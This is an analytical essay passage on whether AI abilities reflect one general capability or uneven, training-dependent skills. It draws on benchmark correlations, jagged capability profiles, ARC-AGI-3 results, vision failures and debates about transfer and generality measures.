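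AI has at times resembled a collection of specialised tools and at times a single general architecture. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

In a deep world, a single insight could raise every score at once, as proponents of the single-core view expect. Progress could still be broad and fast in a contingent world, but only while developers had the resources to keep working on everything.

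A simple example shows why correlations can't distinguish between them. Suppose ten benchmarks measure ten abilities that have nothing in common, and each company divides its budget equally among them. Every score is the sum of a part that depends on the company's budget and a part that is specific to that benchmark. If the budget part has three times the variance of the specific part, any two scores will correlate at:

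3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75

The first principal component will then capture:

(1 + 9 × 0.75) ÷ 10 ≈ 78%

Replacing "budget" with "general ability" changes none of the numbers. Removing the effect of time doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, because some companies have more money than others on any given date.

Real models share much more than their release dates. Krakauer points out that they learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which could make their scores correlate even without a shared mechanism. Companies also train their models to do well on the benchmarks that customers and rivals watch. More computing power lets a company train on more data of every kind.

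The choice of benchmarks adds to the problem. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are widely used, economically valuable and not yet too easy. These criteria are sensible but favour skills that companies already pay to improve. If models made no progress at some obscure skill, there might be no popular benchmark to reveal it. Psychologists face similar difficulties with human tests. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, Federiakin (2025) explains that psychologists try to rule out other causes of a score before treating it as a measure of an ability, and that few AI benchmarks define what they measure as clearly as human tests do.

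Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Companies also spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if every improvement spread to every task. Neither fact is decisive, because specialised data might still improve performance elsewhere, and a mostly deep world could allow small differences in emphasis. Claude's gap in mathematics has recently narrowed, but this is just as ambiguous, since Anthropic might have worked on mathematics directly or its work on programming might have begun to help.

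### Changing one ability at a time

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that was not in their training data. If their scores still followed the general factor, it would be hard to argue that developers had targeted that particular skill. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure what would be unusual.

Haznitrama and colleagues did something close to this with ten models. They adapted three psychological tests: completing a pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The models' combined scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. But scores on the image version of the pattern test correlated at only 0.09 with that average, though psychologists regard such puzzles as one of the best measures of human reasoning.

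The first result favours the deep world and the second shows a limit to it, although ten models are too few for precise estimates. The image result may also reflect poor vision, since the models generally did better when they received the tests as text. All three tests are famous, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of them.

An experiment that changed one ability directly would be more convincing. Researchers could make many copies of one trained model and randomly assign each to extra training in programming, medicine or chess. A control group would receive the same amount of extra training on ordinary text. Researchers would test every copy on all three subjects with new questions. The copies would have the same size, original data and computing budget, so none of these could explain differences between the groups.

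Suppose the programming group gained 10 points in programming. In a deep world, it would also gain more than the control group in both medicine and chess, but in a purely contingent world it would do so in neither.

Large gains in other subjects would still not prove that there was a single ability, because training could also improve many small skills that different tasks share, like Thomson's bonds. The pattern of gains could help to separate these explanations. If every subject depended on one ability, training in programming and training in medicine should help chess by similar amounts, provided they raised that ability by similar amounts. If subjects instead relied on many small skills, training in one should help another more when the two shared more of those skills.

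The researchers would also need to vary the style of the questions. Zhao and colleagues found that learning the multiple-choice format accounted for much of the difference between otherwise similar models, and a copy that learned only the format would appear to have improved at everything. Specialised training can also make a model forget other skills, which would hide real benefits, so each course should include some ordinary text. The experiment should cover models of several sizes, because small models might learn subjects separately while larger ones learn more of what the subjects have in common.

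## What uneven AI abilities show

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Compared with people, though, the best models have a jagged profile, meaning that they do some things far better than almost anyone but fail at others that most people find easy.

AI's strongest results are in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), an unreleased model wrote the proof and GPT-6 Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which includes the problem Byrnes had used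 as an example of an unsolved problem.

Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 easy questions, in groups of four close variants, to measure the low points in AI models' abilities. In one question, the model looks at a picture of coffee mugs and counts those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it names the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and related questions, their average score fell to 86%. Random slips would explain part of the fall, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get all four of four answers right only 89% of the time (0.97^4). With four tries, the same five models succeeded on every group of questions, so they mostly had the skills but used them unreliably. About 73% of wrong answers involved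 visual perception, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

The exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the mistake looked absurd. Someone could exaggerate human failure in the same way by keeping only the sums that calculators get right and people get wrong.

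### Scores on human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) compare AI with people more broadly. They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score AI in ten categories, each worth 10 points, based on the layered model of human intelligence that Carroll helped to establish.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
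|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now well behind the best, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no newer ones on their website.

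The total can be misleading. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI could score 90 and still be unable to store new memories, a form of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a simple average lets great strength in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another. If we multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, both models would get zero.

Developers can also hide a weakness by working around it. For example, they may give a model an entire codebase to read at the start of each job because it can't remember the code from last time. Such workarounds, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions", are expensive and fail when a job requires weeks of accumulated experience.

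### Four explanations

At least four explanations could account for AI's uneven abilities, and more than one may be true. They lead to different expectations about what will happen as models improve.

| Explanation | What to expect as models improve |
|---|---|
| Models lack general reasoning | They keep failing at unfamiliar problems until someone finds the missing mechanism |
| Training data is uneven | A gap closes soon after developers train on that skill, while others remain |
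| Models lack a component, such as memory or good vision | Many tasks improve together when developers add it |
| The human profile is itself uneven | AI passes people at different tasks at different times and never has a humanlike profile |

The case that models lack general reasoning became much weaker in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules and goals players have to discover for themselves. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that in spring 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard version of the test, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

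The standard version of the test lets a model keep only the notes it writes. When ARC Prize also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests, its best score rose to 99.9%, and its score at the low-effort setting rose from 17.5% to 98.0%. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The model was the same in both cases, so much of what had looked like poor reasoning was a memory problem.

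But this was memory within a single game, which is much easier than learning from months of work. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most jobs. ARC Prize does not consider the result proof of AGI.

On some reasoning tasks, models and people also tend to find the same problems hard. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people and models tried to find the best explanation in 160 short problems. People were right 49% of the time on problems that at least 75% of the models failed, and 85% of the time on problems that at least 75% of the models solved.

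### Problems with vision

Poor vision can also look like poor reasoning. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive spatial puzzles like those websites use to block bots. Misreading the picture, most often by misjudging depth, caused 57% of failures, while reasoning errors caused about 36%. Even in puzzles that required models to mentally rotate, fold or cut an object, misreading caused 35 of the 63 failures.

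Better perception also accounted for much of the difference between models. Gemini 4 Argon failed 153 of its 375 attempts and GPT-6 Astra failed 97. Perception errors made up 39 of Gemini's 56 additional failures.

Vision may not be a single missing component, though. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides it into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of them, Qwen-3.8-Max in five and Seed-Evolving in two. If one general visual ability were the only problem, we would expect the model with the best vision to lead in nearly all of them. Differences in either training data or design could explain why the lead changes between abilities.

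People's visual abilities are uneven too. In *FlowBench* (2026), people and models had to work out how objects would be arranged after something moved. People were right 87% of the time about relationships, such as which object was closer, but only 71% of the time about whether objects were within a certain distance. GPT-6 Astra scored 94% and 86%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different sets of questions.

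People often answered as if nothing had moved. They were right 84% of the time when the movement didn't change the answer and 69% of the time when it did. A test made only of questions where it did would make human vision look strangely defective.

### Training for a job and learning one

The most direct way to tell these explanations apart is to measure transfer, which is how much training on one task improves performance on others. Companies' spending is an indirect clue to how much transfer occurs.

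Along with specialised data, AI companies buy many training environments, in which a model practises a particular kind of work, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that these purchases reveal what the companies expect. He says most of this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the spending to the expert systems of earlier decades, when programmers tried to write down specialists' knowledge by hand. Millidge thinks the need for so many expert examples suggests that models still lack the core of learning.

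The purchases may have a simpler explanation. If an environment costs $1 million and 10 million people use the resulting skill, that is 10 cents per person. Buying it could be worthwhile even if every copy of the model could have learned the skill on its own.

Patel accepts this argument for common tools but says that most jobs depend on local knowledge. A biologist told him that part of her work was judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel thought the reply missed the point, because nobody would build a separate training program for each small task in each laboratory. People are valuable partly because they can learn such tasks without a specially built training program.

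Byrnes makes the same contrast with a restaurant. He expects developers to prepare a language model to run one by collecting files from many successful owners or building a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. Human owners don't learn that way, because people, who all have roughly the same brain design, can work out how to run a restaurant or design a product if they want to. One critic saw no important difference, since both processes produce an AI that can do the job, and other AIs could prepare the training. Byrnes answered that the right data may be slow or expensive to collect, or may not exist.

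A reader of Patel's essay suggested that a large group of AIs could overcome this disadvantage. Even if the group needed 1,000 times as much data as a person, tens of thousands of copies could gather experience at once and learn a job faster than a person could. This would not work for tasks that nobody can practise thousands of times, such as winning a real war.

The same reader thought that training in enough varied environments might teach models to handle new ones, much as varied text gave them common sense. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games, nine months after Patel's essay, supports this idea, though the evidence would be weaker if OpenAI had trained the model on many similar games. The results from *Humanity's First Exam* suggest a limit to transfer, because training that made models excellent at mathematics did not make their perception reliable. Neither result comes from a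 controlled test, since the developers changed many things at once.

### Strange intelligence

In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society pointed out that he had given no definition or test, and that researchers have never agreed on one. AI's uneven abilities make agreement harder because people can reasonably disagree about which abilities matter most.

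Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that there is no correct measure of general intelligence. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals, and say that it is more general when it works for more goals in more environments. But there are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to list them or decide how much each should count. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, while an equally reasonable one might give a very different score. They conclude that general intelligence is not one quantity.

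Chilson and Schwitzgebel, like LeCun, think people overlook how specialised humans are. We can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads. They call humanlike patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman skills alongside surprising errors. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so do people, as optical illusions show. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore don't think one absurd mistake is enough to show that a system lacks general intelligence. They also give little weight to a high score on an IQ test, which may reveal little about what else an AI can do.

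Some evidence from older models fits this view. In *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The models' rankings on two common-sense benchmarks were only weakly correlated with their rankings on a third (0.20 and 0.06). A label that makes sense for people may therefore cover several unrelated skills in a small model.

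The weights given to different abilities affect a ranking only when each system is better at something. GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks's categories, so no choice of positive weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The purpose of a comparison can also determine the weights. A forecaster who wants to know when AI could take over AI research has good reason to give more weight to programming than to recognising music. The resulting ranking can answer the forecaster's question even though it isn't a universal measure of intelligence.

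Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, similarly argue that researchers can measure how broadly a model performs without assuming that it has one underlying intelligence. They also want to know how its successes are spread across easy and hard tasks. Suppose there are ten tasks with difficulties from 1 to 10. Model A solves tasks 1 to 5, while model B solves tasks 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10. Both solve half, but B's successes are more scattered. The spread depends on the squared distance of each solved task from the model's average:

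A: (1 − 3)² + (2 − 3)² + (3 − 3)² + (4 − 3)² + (5 − 3)² = 10

B: (1 − 5)² + (2 − 5)² + (3 − 5)² + (9 − 5)² + (10 − 5)² = 70

Dhar and colleagues define generality as one divided by the spread, which makes A about 2.6 times as general as B (√70 ÷ √10). But this comparison requires an agreed order of difficulty. If we ranked the tasks by how hard they are for AI, B might have the smaller spread. The measure works best for comparing systems that have difficulty with the same tasks, so it can't fully resolve Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection when the comparison is between AI and people.

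### One scale, one core or a few insights

The unevenness of AI abilities is strong evidence against putting AI and people on a single scale. A statement such as "AI is halfway to human level" means little without a list of tasks and a way to weigh them.

Unevenness is much weaker evidence against a single core. One learning procedure can produce uneven skills if its experience is uneven, or if the system lacks good vision or a lasting memory. Unevenness is a problem for the stricter claim in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. A model that learns new games more efficiently than most people but can't retain what it learns from one job to the next doesn't fit neatly into either category. It fits Byrnes's view better, because he expects language models to have impressive skills but lack the ability to keep building on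 new ideas.

We also can't count the missing insights by counting the gaps in AI abilities. Preserving Astra's reasoning was enough to raise its score across a set of different games. A good method of long-term learning might likewise improve AI performance in thousands of jobs at once. Other gaps, such as those in particular visual skills, might need a lot of separate training but no new insight.

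If long-term learning is the main missing piece, its arrival could cause a jump. Patel agrees that the sudden appearance of a complete solution would give its owner a decisive lead, but he expects a weak version first, which would take five to ten years to reach human level. GPT-3 showed that a model could learn from examples in its prompt, and developers then spent years improving that ability. Patel also expects rival companies to copy the first useful version quickly, and each additional thousand working copies of an AI to learn fewer new things. If he is right, one insight could fill many of the gaps in the profile without a sudden jump.
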